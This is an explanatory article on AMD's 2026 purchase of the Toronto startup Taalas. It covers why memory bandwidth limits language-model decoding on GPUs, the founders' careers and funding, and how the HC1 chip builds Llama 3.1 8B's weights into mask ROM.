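# AMD's acquisition of Taalas, a maker of chips with AI models built into the silicon

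## What did AMD buy, and what problem do Taalas chips address?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American designer of processors and graphics chips, agreed on 6 August 2026 to buy Taalas, a Toronto startup, and announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete. The Korean journalist 박, citing AMD's quarterly report, puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, part of it conditional (*AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, 2026). Taalas designs hardwired chips, whose physical structure contains the weights of one AI model, the numbers it learned in training. A finished chip runs only that model (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026).

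Being unable to change models is a major drawback for any computer chip, and the reason for accepting it is how language models generate text. In its August announcement, AMD (2026) credited Taalas with reducing the "compute and memory bottlenecks" of general-purpose chips. Memory is the more important bottleneck, because when a chip generates an answer for a single user, its arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory.

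### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over huge amounts of text and gradually corrects the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is using the trained model to produce answers, which requires reading the weights constantly but not changing them.

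The model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook on scaling models, describes inference as two distinct tasks. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it.

Prefill also produces the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. Without it, the chip would have to process the entire text again for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation. For Llama 3 8B, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion weights, the cache is larger than the model at about 128,000 tokens of text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates a cache of 537 megabytes at about 4,000 tokens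 and 17.2 gigabytes (GB) at about 128,000.

Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, and fetches them as needed. The same GPU can run a different model by loading different weights. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) notes that this lets one server run thousands of models, but that it takes power and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

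### Why memory limits decode

Take Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. At the common precision of 2 bytes per weight, 8 billion weights occupy 16 GB. The model is dense, which means that every weight takes part in producing every token, so the GPU must read all 16 GB to write one token. NVIDIA gives the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes, or 4,800 GB, a second. Then:

16 GB ÷ 4,800 GB per second ≈ 3.3 milliseconds per token, or about 300 tokens a second.

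One user of one H200 therefore gets at most about 300 tokens a second. This limit comes almost entirely from the time it takes to read the weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 16 billion operations in total, and Patel and Singh list the H200 at about 990 trillion operations a second at this precision. The calculations for a token would take 16 microseconds, while reading the weights takes about two hundred times as long. A GPU with arithmetic units ten times as fast would still generate about 300 tokens a second for this user.

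Prefill avoids this problem because the GPU can read each weight once and apply it to every token of the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt needs about 16 milliseconds of arithmetic at peak speed and 3.3 milliseconds to read the weights, so arithmetic limits the speed. Writing an answer of the same length takes at least 3.3 seconds. *FengHuang (2025)*, a paper on memory systems for inference, reports that decode needs roughly a hundred times as many bytes per operation as prefill in Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

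The ceiling of 300 tokens a second rests on assumptions that engineers can relax. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits the model shrinks to 4 GB and the ceiling rises to about 1,200 tokens a second, though the answers may get worse. Several GPUs can divide the weights and read their shares simultaneously, but they must then exchange results for every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) warns that network delays matter a great deal for such small, frequent messages. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield more than one token. A mixture-of-experts model, unlike a dense one, uses only some of its weights for each token. These techniques help by reducing the bytes read per token or adding bandwidth,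 which is good evidence that memory bandwidth is the limit.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They also find that HBM became about 35 percent more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper. Patel and Singh also point to an HBM shortage that began in 2025 and that the International Energy Agency expects to last until at least the end of 2027. A chip that needs no HBM would avoid both the shortage and the delay of fetching data from HBM.

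### What batching does and does not fix

The standard way to keep a GPU's arithmetic units from sitting idle is to serve many users at once. The GPU collects requests into a batch, reads each weight once, and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch. *5 Scheduling Bottlenecks*, a chapter of an online book, gives an example with round numbers for an Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor. In its example, the GPU generates about 30 tokens a second for one request and about 1,500 in total for a batch of 64. Total throughput rises fifty-fold, but each user in the batch receives only about 23 tokens a second, compared with 30 for a single user.

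The KV cache makes the trade-off worse. Users can share the weights, but each user's conversation needs its own cache, which the GPU must also read for every token. *What is your GPU*, from the research institute imec, traces the tension between the system's throughput and each user's speed to these separate caches. The table extends the H200 example to show how the tension grows. It assumes Llama 3 8B at 2 bytes per weight and about 4,000 tokens of text per user, which makes each cache 537 megabytes. The speeds are upper limits based on memory bandwidth alone, and real systems are slower.

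| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second per user | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 290 | 290 |
| 8 | 20.3 GB | 237 | 1,890 |
| 64 | 50.4 GB | 95 | 6,100 |
| 200 | 123.4 GB | 39 | 7,780 |

Batching up to eight users barely slows each one. At 64 users, the GPU produces 21 times as much text as for one user, but each user waits three times as long for it. Going from 64 users to 200 raises throughput by just over a quarter and cuts each user's speed by more than half, because caches then make up most of the data the GPU reads from memory. With longer conversations, this happens at fewer users. After loading the weights, an H200 has about 125 GB of memory left, enough for about 230 caches of 4,000 tokens but only seven of 128,000.

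Even so, operators have a financial incentive to use large batches. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) estimates the cost of running DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, on a server with eight H100s. With sixteen users at 17 tokens a second each, a million tokens cost about $21. With a hundred users at 6 tokens a second each, the cost falls to $9.41. The paper promotes a competing chip from the firm Skymizer, and the exact dollar figures depend on its assumptions about prices and electricity. But the larger batch is cheaper per token regardless of those assumptions, because the server costs nearly the same per hour in both cases and produces more than twice as much text with a hundred users.

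So a GPU can generate text cheaply for many users at once or quickly for a few. By the table's figures, the weights make up 97 percent of the data read per token for a single user, but only 13 percent for 200 users. A chip that never has to fetch its weights would therefore most help users who want speed and would otherwise have to pay for a GPU that serves very few others.

### Why the speed of one user matters

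Much AI work benefits little from faster responses. A company that summarises a million documents overnight cares about throughput and cost, and Ma and Patterson say such offline jobs don't need quick responses. A person reading a short answer also gains little once the text appears faster than they can read it.

A coding agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, by reading files, reasoning about them, writing code, running tests and revising the code based on the results. Nobody reads most of this text as it appears, so it is useful to generate it faster than a person can read. Each step also depends on the last, so the agent can't do them all at once. Suppose a task requires 20,000 tokens in sequence. Decode takes eight and a half minutes at 39 tokens a second, the speed in the batch of 200, and 69 seconds at 290. The whole task speeds up by less, because faster decode doesn't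 shorten the time the tests take to run. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the post that launched Taalas's first chip, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic complains that coding assistants "can ponder for minutes" and break a programmer's concentration. He was promoting a faster chip, but these decode times support his complaint.

Reasoning models have made the waits longer because they write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before answering. Ma and Patterson observe that this delays both the first token the user sees and the last.

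In a voice assistant, the delay before the first word matters far more than the speed afterward. People speak at around 150 words a minute, which is three or four tokens a second, and even the slowest speed in the table is ten times faster than that, so extra speed doesn't help once the assistant has begun to talk. But if the model first writes 300 tokens of hidden reasoning, the listener hears silence for nearly eight seconds at 39 tokens a second, compared with about one second at 290. A developer whose model runs at the slower speed must either accept the pause, which is awkward in conversation, or let the model think less.

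### Bringing the weights closer

One way to speed up decode is to keep the weights on the processor chip. The usual on-chip memory is SRAM, which is fast and rewritable but takes far more area per bit than HBM. According to Patel and Singh, a chip from Groq, an American company that took this approach, has 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 17 times that of the H200's HBM, but only 230 megabytes of capacity. Llama 3 8B at 2 bytes per weight would need about 70 such chips for its weights alone. For a model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh count about 576 chips across nine racks, which deliver about 300 tokens per second per user. Cerebras, another American company, instead makes a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM-only designs insufficient because language models soon outgrew them and both companies had to add external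 memory.

Bajic describes the same dilemma as a divide between memory and compute. DRAM, the type of memory inside HBM, is dense and cheap, but manufacturers cannot make it in the process they use for processors. The memory they can make on the processor is faster to access but takes up more space per bit. Bajic claims that off-chip DRAM is "thousands of times slower" than on-chip memory. This fits a Cerebras wafer, whose total bandwidth is roughly 4,400 times that of an H200, but the much smaller Groq chip has only 17 times the H200's bandwidth.

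SRAM and HBM are both rewritable, but the weights don't change during inference. Ma and Patterson rely on this when they recommend research on storing weights in stacks of flash memory, an idea that the memory maker SanDisk first proposed. Flash stores about ten times as much as HBM but wears out if it is rewritten often. Taalas goes further and fixes the weights in the silicon at manufacture, in a form that Bajic says matches the density of DRAM. In the H200 example, this would remove the need to fetch 16 GB of weights for every token. The KV cache changes with each token and would still need rewritable memory, so a hardwired chip is also limited in how much text and how many users it can handle.

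## Who founded Taalas, and how did it reach a first chip?

Ljubisa Bajic, his wife Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in August 2023. All three had worked at AMD and then at Tenstorrent, another Toronto chip startup. At Taalas, Ljubisa Bajic became chief executive, Lejla Bajic chief operating officer and Ignjatovic chief technology officer. They showed their first chip to the public in February 2026 and agreed to sell the company to AMD less than six months later.

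### Careers at AMD and Nvidia

The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) traces the three founders' careers. Ljubisa Bajic began by designing video encoders at Teralogic and Oak Technology after the dot-com boom. He then joined AMD, where he became an architect and senior manager for chips that combine a CPU with a GPU. He spent a year at Nvidia as a senior architect, returned to AMD for two years as a director of integrated circuit design, and left to start Tenstorrent.

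Lejla Bajic began as a software engineer at Altera, which makes chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. She moved to ATI, the Canadian graphics company that AMD bought in 2006, and eventually became a senior manager of systems engineering at AMD. Ignjatovic was a senior design engineer on AMD's GPUs and on its processors that combine a CPU and a GPU. When Ljubisa Bajic left AMD, Ignjatovic took over his job as director of chip design.

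### Tenstorrent

Ljubisa Bajic founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in March 2016, according to *Toronto’s Taalas sells to AMD as AI inference market heats up* (Hemmadi, 2026). Ignjatovic joined the company as vice president of hardware engineering after nine months in his new post at AMD. Lejla Bajic joined in October 2017 in the same role she had held at AMD.

Tenstorrent set out to build programmable AI chips. Data Center Dynamics describes its products as scalable accelerators for data centres and for devices outside them, and BetaKit's *Tenstorrent founder reveals new AI chip startup Taalas with $50 million* says the company designs its computers for both training and inference. A chip that also trains models has to keep the weights in rewritable memory and cope with models that don't exist yet when engineers design it. A 2022 conference biography, MIT Technology Review's *Ljubisa Bajic*,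 presents the "exponentially growing complexity of AI models" as the problem Tenstorrent meant to solve. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company was valued at $1 billion after a $200 million funding round.

Bajic was Tenstorrent's chief executive for most of his time there, and BetaKit also lists chief technology officer and president among his former titles. Jim Keller, a well-known chip executive and early investor in the company, succeeded him. Hemmadi writes that Bajic handed over the top job in January 2023, but Data Center Dynamics reports that the two swapped jobs in October 2022. Perhaps they changed roles in the autumn and the company made it formal in the new year.

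The Next Platform reports that Ljubisa Bajic decided to leave Tenstorrent when it brought in Keller. The article quotes Bajic at length about his technology but not about why he left, so the reporter's account is weak evidence of a quarrel or a loss of faith in programmable chips. Lejla Bajic left at the same time. After a six-month break, Ljubisa Bajic began work on a different idea for inference.

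Tenstorrent continued without them. Clarke's *Tenstorrent founder forms AI startup Taalas, raises $50 million* describes its focus under Keller as connecting AI with RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. In November 2023, Tenstorrent moved its headquarters and legal home to Santa Clara, California.

### From a programmable chip to a single model

Bajic told The Next Platform that the founders originally had a broader aim than building a chip for one model. They wanted to "remove the barrier between memory and compute altogether", so that a chip would no longer spend most of its time fetching weights. Some ways of doing this need years of research into new kinds of memory, and the founders did not want to behave like "research profs" and find after three years that their device didn't work. Read-only memory (ROM), whose contents are fixed at the factory,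 was the only method they saw that would lead to a product on a predictable schedule.

That choice tied each chip to one model, a limitation the founders at first accepted to make the design practical. But when they studied the approach in detail, Bajic recalled, they found it "even better than we thought". Circuits that never have to change can be far simpler, and therefore smaller, than circuits that must handle any model. Bajic claims that a single transistor can both store a weight and multiply by it.

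Taalas has since argued for the single-model chip as a principle. *The Model is The Computer*, a page on the company's website, argues that AI needs a thousandfold improvement in efficiency and that programmable computers cannot come close to it. It proposes that the model become the machine itself instead of software simulated on a general-purpose machine. Users could still program it by giving it instructions in ordinary language. This reasonably answers the worry that a fixed chip can do only one thing, since one language model can summarise, translate and write code, but it doesn't help a user who wants a better model.

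When AMD announced the purchase in August 2026, Bajic again described the plan as deliberate from the start, saying in AMD's release that the founders had created Taalas to rethink inference "by building the hardware around the model". The history in the February interview is messier but probably more accurate, because it explains why the founders accepted such a severe restriction. The change of direction must have come early, because by March 2024, seven months after the founding, Taalas was already advertising a service for turning models into chips.

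Earlier chips had also mapped AI models onto hardware, but Taalas made the mapping permanent. The Next Platform points out that reconfigurable chips and the first generation of AI accelerators laid out a model's calculations across the hardware, to some extent, and passed data through them. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) similarly describes the machines the founders worked on at Tenstorrent as mapping the structure of a neural network onto silicon.

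### Funding and a late first chip

Taalas worked without publicity until 6 March 2024, when it announced that it had raised $50 million in two rounds. Quiet Capital, a venture capital firm, and Pierre Lamond led both. Lamond is an investor whose career in chips began in the 1960s and included Fairchild Semiconductor and National Semiconductor. In comments that Silicon Semiconductor published, he called chipmaking "a difficult and risky endeavour" and praised the founders' record as second to none. Lamond had money in the company, but Taalas had no chip yet, so the founders' record was most of what any investor could judge.

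Taalas (2024) predicted a thousandfold improvement in the cost of AI and a single chip that could outperform a small data centre of GPUs. Matt Humphrey, a partner at Quiet Capital, expected the technology to allow models 10 to 100 times larger and to run powerful models on any consumer device. The first product fell well short of these predictions. According to Converge Digest, Taalas claims it has roughly ten times the speed of existing hardware, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The chip's card draws about 200 watts, which is practical in a server but too much for a phone.

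The chip also came later than planned. In March 2024, Taalas intended to tape out its first chip (send the finished design to the factory) in the third quarter of that year and deliver it to early customers in the first quarter of 2025. The public first saw the chip, called HC1, on 19 February 2026, almost a year after the end of that quarter. Such delays are common with new chips. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months, but that period covers adapting an existing design to a new model, and the underlying design took most of two and a half years.

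HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the small Meta model in the earlier examples. Taalas let anyone try the chip through a public chatbot, and developers could apply for access to run their own tests. The company kept the details of the circuits secret. Its speed figures came from its own measurements, but outsiders could see from the chatbot that a hardwired chip worked and answered quickly.

In the same month Taalas raised another $169 million. SiliconANGLE names Quiet Capital, Fidelity and Lamond as the investors and gives a total of about $219 million, the sum of the two announced amounts. Hemmadi cites a total of $228.6 million from PitchBook, a database of private investments, which is about $10 million more than the announced amounts.

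### Twenty-four people and $30 million

In a statement that Converge Digest quotes, Bajic credited Taalas's first chip to "a team of 24 team members, and a total of just $30M spent". He argued that clear goals and discipline had achieved what "brute force cannot".

Other details support the figures, although most of them also come from the company. Converge Digest found 24 Taalas employees on LinkedIn. The Next Platform counted 25 at the launch, most of them engineers from AMD, Apple, Google, Nvidia and Tenstorrent, and reported that Taalas had more than $170 million left. The spending is plausible too. If 24 people worked for two and a half years, $30 million comes to $500,000 per person-year, which would have to cover salaries, design software and the factory's charges. If the team was smaller at first, as is usual, the amount per person was higher.

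Bajic said that the engineers designed everything from scratch instead of saving money with ready-made parts, often working transistor by transistor and drawing layouts by hand. He compared the effort to chip design in the 1970s. A small team could do this partly because the chip has no HBM and doesn't need the large body of software that lets a GPU run any model.

A comparison with a GPU's development budget may overstate what the $30 million bought. Meta had already paid to train the model and released its weights openly. SiliconANGLE calls HC1 a test chip, and Taalas was only beginning to move its cards towards production at the launch. A company that sells chips in volume also needs sales staff, customer support and a stock of finished hardware. Taalas had started to prepare for this by hiring Paresh Kharya, who had managed AI hardware products at Google Cloud, as vice president of products.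 Still, $30 million is a small sum for a working chip of a new type. Taalas had announced $50 million in funding by 2024, so it could have paid for HC1 without the 2026 round.

### The return to AMD

In February, Taalas had more than five times as much in the bank as it had spent since its founding, so it does not seem to have sold because it was running out of money, although its plans for much larger models would have cost more. Bajic said he joined AMD for "scale, engineering resources and global reach", all of which a firm of 25 people lacks.

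The plan in August was for the Toronto team to join AMD's Artificial Intelligence Group, under senior vice president Vamsi Boppana, once the deal closed. Boppana's statement on closing day, as 박 reports it, covered what Taalas adds to AMD's products but not jobs or offices.

Futurum, a research firm that does business with companies it covers, expects AMD to have the founders work on more than successors to HC1. It thinks they will help large customers decide which parts of their workloads to build into hardware and which to leave programmable. It argues that they could start quickly because they "grew up" on the instruction sets of AMD's GPUs, the commands that those chips accept. This probably overstates their head start. Ljubisa Bajic left AMD in 2016 and the other two had left by October 2017, so all three had been away for almost nine years or more when AMD announced the deal. Their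 experience of designing processors and working at AMD is still relevant, but they will have to catch up on several generations of GPUs.

AMD has made only a general promise about where the team will work. In its August release, it described the purchase as part of "a continued commitment to retaining and growing Canadian talent", but did not commit to a number of jobs, a period for keeping them or a Toronto office. AMD does have practical reasons to leave the engineers where they are, because people who know how to build hardwired chips are scarce and it has run a major office in Markham, just outside Toronto, since it bought ATI.

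In 2025 AMD struck a deal to hire the engineers of Untether AI, another Toronto startup that made inference chips, and Untether then closed. Hemmadi concludes that Toronto has lost all three of its prominent chip startups, now that Tenstorrent has moved to California and Taalas has been sold. That would be true even if AMD kept every Taalas engineer in Canada, because a company in Santa Clara now makes the decisions about the technology.

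## How does Taalas build an AI model into a chip?

Taalas starts with the file of weights that a developer produces by training a model. It rounds each weight to a few bits, converts the rounded weight into a tiny wiring pattern, and has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC print those patterns in two metal layers of a chip. The other layers are the same for every model. Taalas has described most of these steps in public, but it keeps secret the circuit that multiplies by a weight. Outsiders' knowledge of that circuit comes from patents, interviews and simple arithmetic.

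### The first chip

TSMC makes HC1 in its 6-nanometre process, which is older than those used for current data-centre GPUs. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) lists 53 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimetre die (a single piece of silicon). That is close to the largest area a chip factory can print in one exposure. The die contains all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B.

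HC1 has no HBM, and Bajic says it also does without stacked chips, liquid cooling and high-speed external connections. It doesn't need them because very little data has to enter or leave the chip. At the 17,000 tokens a second that Taalas reports for one user, the tokens themselves amount to less than 70 kilobytes a second. By contrast, the H200 in the earlier example has to fetch 16 GB for every token.

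HC1 has fewer than seven transistors per weight for storage, arithmetic and everything else on the chip, which limits how it can work. SRAM uses six transistors per bit, so storing 8 billion weights in SRAM at only 3 bits each would take 144 billion transistors. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit weight and adds the result needs over 200 transistors. Giving every weight its own circuit would therefore take over 1.6 trillion transistors, about thirty times HC1's total. So Taalas must use a denser memory than SRAM, and many weights must share the same arithmetic circuits.

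### Rounding the weights

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B with 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 values. Taalas first quantizes the model, which reduces the number of bits per weight. According to Bajic's launch post, HC1 uses a "custom 3-bit base data type" and combines 3-bit weights, which allow 8 values, with 6-bit weights, which allow 64.

Suppose a 3-bit format has eight evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.75. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25, which is about a third too small. A 6-bit format has 64 values over nearly the same range, so the weight becomes 0.375 and the error almost disappears. Engineers usually use the longer format only for the weights where rounding causes the most harm. Taalas has not said which weights in HC1 have 6 bits, or how many. Depending on the number, the model takes up between 3 and 6 GB, compared with 16 GB in Meta's version.

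Bajic admits that this rounding causes "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks", but his post gives no test scores. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing chip, estimates that the 8-billion-weight model in HC1 answers about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights. If that is right, the rounding has removed most of the advantage of using the larger model. The estimate comes from a competitor, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test, but it is consistent with Bajic's admission. A GPU operator who is unhappy with a 3-bit model can load an 8-bit version of it, but the owner of an HC1 cannot change the rounding.

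The 3-bit and 6-bit formats seem to conflict with Bajic's statement to The Next Platform in the same month that a single transistor can store four bits. He may have meant the memory cell's capacity, not the format of HC1's weights. A cell with 16 possible states can hold a 3-bit weight and leave half of them unused. Or he may have been thinking of Taalas's second-generation chips, which use a standard 4-bit format. For HC1, the launch post is the better guide because Taalas describes that chip specifically there and admits a weakness. *Exstill* gives the same formats but takes them from Taalas, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

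The phrase "3-bit base" suggests how the two formats could share one kind of circuit. A 6-bit weight can be split into two 3-bit parts, *a* and *b*, with the value 8*a* + *b*. To multiply an input *x* by this weight, a chip could compute *ax* and *bx*, shift *ax* left by three binary places and add *bx*. Taalas has not confirmed that HC1 works this way.

### Turning numbers into wiring

Taalas stores the rounded weights in mask ROM, a grid of horizontal wires, called word lines, and vertical wires, called bit lines, with a transistor at each crossing. MSOE's lecture slides *ROM* explain that a bit's value depends on whether the transistor connects the two lines. The factory can make the connection with a via, a small vertical piece of metal between layers, or leave the via out.

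To read a row, the chip switches on its word line. Each connected transistor then changes the voltage on its bit line, and a circuit called a sense amplifier detects the change at the end of the line. Vias can't be changed after manufacture, so engineers have mostly used mask ROM for small amounts of fixed data, such as the instructions a device runs when it starts up.

A transistor can store more than one bit if the factory can choose among more than two options for it. *Two bits per transistor* (2018) describes a ROM of this kind in Intel's 8087, an early chip for floating-point arithmetic. Four bits require 16 options. For example, the factory could connect each transistor to any one of 16 wires.

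Taalas has applied for patents on several dense memories. Trea's patent listing, *Lejla Bajic*, includes a January 2025 Taalas application for a "multibit high density read only memory". In *Ankhdjet*, Pai (2026) examines another Taalas application, for a ROM with one transistor per cell. Vias determine which bit line each cell connects to, and cells share some of their connections to save space. The applications show that Taalas was working on the kind of cell Bajic describes, but they don't prove that HC1 contains either memory, because companies often patent circuits they never build.

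Software has to convert the file of weights into billions of such connections. Taalas keeps its software private, but Pai, an independent researcher, has published an open-source program that does a similar job for models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. It cuts each layer's table of weights into blocks and writes each block as a grid of plus signs, minus signs and zeros. A second program then uses the grid to place the vias. A plus connects the transistor to one bit line, a minus connects it to another, and a zero connects it to neither. When Pai ran a Microsoft model with 2.08 billion such weights through the first program, it produced 128,400 blocks whose weights exactly matched the original file.

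### How one transistor could multiply

Bajic says that the method for storing a weight and multiplying by it in one transistor is "fully digital", a "clever trick" that Taalas did not want to publicise. Taken literally, the claim that one transistor does both is hard to believe, because a transistor in a digital circuit is a switch, and one switch can't multiply two numbers of several bits each.

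But a switch can select a product that another circuit has already calculated. With 4-bit weights, any input has only 16 possible products. If the input is 5 and the weights range from 0 to 15, a shared circuit calculates 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75, and sends each product along its own wire, one bit at a time. A cell with the weight 3 connects to the wire that carries 15, and its transistor passes 15 on for addition. The position of the connection both stores the weight and selects the product.

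In the largest weight tables inside Llama 3.1 8B's layers, each input is normally multiplied by 14,336 weights. The shared circuit would need only 16 multiplications per input. This method would also explain why Taalas uses so few bits, because 8-bit weights would require 256 products and 256 wires. Trea lists a July 2025 Taalas application for an accelerator that uses memory with encoded parameters (another word for weights). That description fits a cell that stores a code for selecting a product. Taalas has not confirmed this reconstruction.

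Pai gives a different account, in which HC1 reads each weight out of the ROM as ordinary bits and multiplies in separate circuits. This is also an inference, because Pai notes that the patent application describes the design only as far as the sense amplifier and leaves out the arithmetic. The transistor count doesn't show which account is right. An ordinary ROM with one bit per transistor would need 24 billion transistors for 3-bit weights, leaving 29 billion for the rest of the chip. If most weights had 6 bits, storage alone would take up to 48 billion, which would make an ordinary ROM impractical.

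Bajic describes HC1 as fully digital, which rules out a third possibility, analogue computing, in which the strength of a voltage or current represents a number. *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros*, a peer-reviewed paper, presents a ROM that stores several bits per transistor and multiplies and adds within the memory, but designs like this usually rely on analogue signals.

Whichever method Taalas uses, the chip has to add up the products. Even a single-bit adder takes about two dozen transistors, so HC1 can't have one for every weight. It must read the ROM in portions and reuse the same adders. How it does this may affect its speed as much as the one-transistor multiplication does, but Taalas has said much less about it.

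### One token's path through the chip

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. When a token arrives, the chip looks up its list in a table and passes it through the model's 32 layers in order, each of which adjusts the numbers.

A layer first relates the token to the text before it, a step called attention. The chip multiplies the token's list by three tables of weights from the ROM. This produces a query, which represents what to look for in earlier text, and a key and a value, which later tokens will use. The chip stores the key and value in the KV cache, which is held in SRAM. It then compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far and blends their values according to how well each key matches. A fourth table of weights converts the blend back into 4,096 numbers, which the chip adds to the token's list.

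The second half of the layer uses three larger tables, which contain about four-fifths of the layer's 218 million weights. It works only on the current token and does not use the cache. After the last layer, another table converts the list into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary. The system uses these scores to pick the next token, which then goes through all 32 layers.

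According to Pai, the chip reads the weights once per token from nearby ROM, so they never travel to a distant processor. Separate digital circuits, which hold no weights, carry out the comparisons in the attention step. At 17,000 tokens a second, the ROM must supply between 51 and 102 terabytes a second, depending on the mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, compared with 4.8 terabytes a second from the H200's HBM.

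At the same speed, the chip has 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds per layer, which is enough time to reuse the adders. If the chip runs at a billion cycles a second, a typical order of magnitude, each layer has about 1,800 cycles to process its 218 million weights, or around 120,000 weights per cycle. That would be a lot to read from a GPU's memory, but a modest number for a ROM spread across the whole die.

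### What has to stay rewritable

HC1 pairs its ROM with SRAM for everything that changes while the model runs. Taalas calls the two parts the "mask ROM recall fabric" and the "SRAM recall fabric". *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, says the SRAM holds the KV cache and fine-tuned weights. The launch post says users can configure the length of the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) but doesn't say how much SRAM the chip has.

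The transistor count sets an upper limit on how much text the chip can handle at once. Suppose the weights take only one transistor each, or 8 billion in total, and the other 45 billion are all used for SRAM. The chip would then have about 940 megabytes of SRAM. Llama 3.1 8B's cache takes 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, so this is enough for about 7,000 tokens, shared among all the chip's users. The true limit at this precision must be lower, because the chip also needs transistors for arithmetic. Taalas could fit more text by storing the cache in fewer bits, but even at 4 bits per number the limit would be below 30,000 tokens, compared with about 128,000 for Llama 3.1 on a GPU. HC1 is therefore much better suited to short exchanges than to long documents or large codebases.

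HC1's SRAM must also hold any low-rank adapters (LoRA), which adjust a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. For a table of weights *W*, LoRA adds two narrow tables, *A* and *B*, and computes *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*) instead of *Wx*. HC1 reads *W* from the ROM and *A* and *B* from the SRAM. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If the narrow tables have a width of 16, which is common, *A* and *B* together contain 131,000 weights, or 0.8 percent as many.

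An adapter of this width for all the main tables in Llama's 32 layers has about 42 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take 84 megabytes, as much as the cache for 640 tokens. The chip has room for one such adapter, but storing a different one for each of ten customers would use up most of its SRAM even in the best case. An adapter can teach the model a style or a specialised task, but it can't undo the rounding of 8 billion weights or turn Llama into a much better model. Buyers therefore still have to decide what to do when the model becomes outdated.

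Taalas planned for this combination of fixed and adjustable parts. Trea lists a Taalas patent application from July 2025 for a "computing architecture with model core and fine-tuning portion". The company has also tried to patent a new kind of rewritable memory, which stores data in loops of inverters, simple circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. In a January 2026 response, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Integrated Random Access Memory Using Inverter Loops*, the US examiner rejected 14 of the 20 claims because earlier patents disclosed the ideas or made them obvious, but found that the other six would be acceptable if Taalas rewrote them. No public evidence shows that HC1 uses this memory, but Taalas has good reason to look for alternatives to SRAM, which limits how much text its chips can handle.

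### Two layers and two months

A chip like HC1 has about 100 manufacturing layers. The factory makes the transistors first, then adds the metal wiring above them, using a patterned plate called a photomask for each exposure. According to The Next Platform, switching to a new model changes only two of the metal layers. The transistors, the SRAM and most of the wiring stay the same, so Taalas doesn't have to design a new chip and TSMC doesn't have to make a full set of masks.

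The two layers can change both the weights and the route that data takes through the chip, so the new model doesn't need exactly the same structure as Llama, but it has to fit into the basic chip's ROM and SRAM. A much larger model needs several chips or a denser design, such as the planned HC2. Chip companies used a similar method in the early 2000s for products called structured ASICs, in which a customer's design determined only some of the wiring on a standard chip.

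Pai's work supports the idea that the weights can be confined to such a small part of the design. Pai used the same software and settings to produce complete chip layouts for two sets of weights, and the layouts differed only in the pattern that encodes the weights. Both passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks. The designs were far smaller than HC1 and used a much older 130-nanometre process.

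According to The Next Platform and the newsletter article, Taalas's two-month period for a new model ends with cards that plug into a server and run the model. The period should therefore include rounding the weights, generating and checking the two layers, making the masks, finishing the wafers (the discs of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once), and packaging and testing the chips. It doesn't include training the model or designing the basic chip. A customer also can't infer from it how long thousands of cards would take to arrive.

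Two months would be very fast for a chip built from bare silicon, since a wafer typically spends about three months in the factory at this level of technology. The schedule probably depends on TSMC making wafers in advance, up to the first of the two custom layers, and storing them until a model is ready. How much time this saves depends on where those layers are. If they are just above the transistors, the memory cells can be compact, but TSMC still has to add all the upper wiring afterwards. Nearly the whole wafer can be made in advance if the custom layers are near the top. The Next Platform doesn't say which two layers Taalas changes.

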